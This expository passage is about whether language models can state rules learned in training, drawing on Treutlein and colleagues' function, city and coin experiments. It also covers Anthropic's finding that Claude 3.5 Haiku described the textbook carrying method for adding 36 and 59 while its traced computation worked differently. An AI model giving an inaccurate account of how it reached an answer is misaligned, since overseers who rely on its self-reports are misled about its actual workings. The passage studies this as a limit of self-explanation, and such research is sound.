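Training on text also lets a model put what it has learned into words. Treutlein and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3.5 models on only the inputs and outputs of simple functions, and the models could then define most of those functions. They also fine-tuned a model on distances between an unnamed city and known cities, and it could identify the unnamed city as Paris. Other models trained on the results of individual coin flips could tell whether a coin was biased.

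In each case, the model had to infer the rule during training, because the questions afterwards included no examples. Fine-tuning generally worked better than putting examples in the prompt. However, the ability to infer rules this way was unreliable, especially for smaller models and more complicated structures.

These experiments show that a pretrained model can state an explicit rule after training on bare answers, but they don't separate the contributions of text and examples. The examples determined which function was right. Pretraining supplied the words for defining it and probably also made functions like x + 14 familiar candidates. A model with no prior exposure to the idea of adding a constant would face a harder problem, and Treutlein and colleagues did not test one.

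A model can also define a function correctly without describing how it calculates the outputs. When Anthropic's researchers asked Claude 3.5 Haiku how it had added 36 and 59, it gave the textbook method of adding the ones, carrying the 1 and then adding the tens. But the tracing had shown that it used an estimate and a table of endings instead. The model had learned to add and to explain addition from different evidence, so its explanation can be mathematically correct and still be wrong about how the model adds. Similarly, a model that correctly writes x + 14 may compute the function's outputs in some other way.
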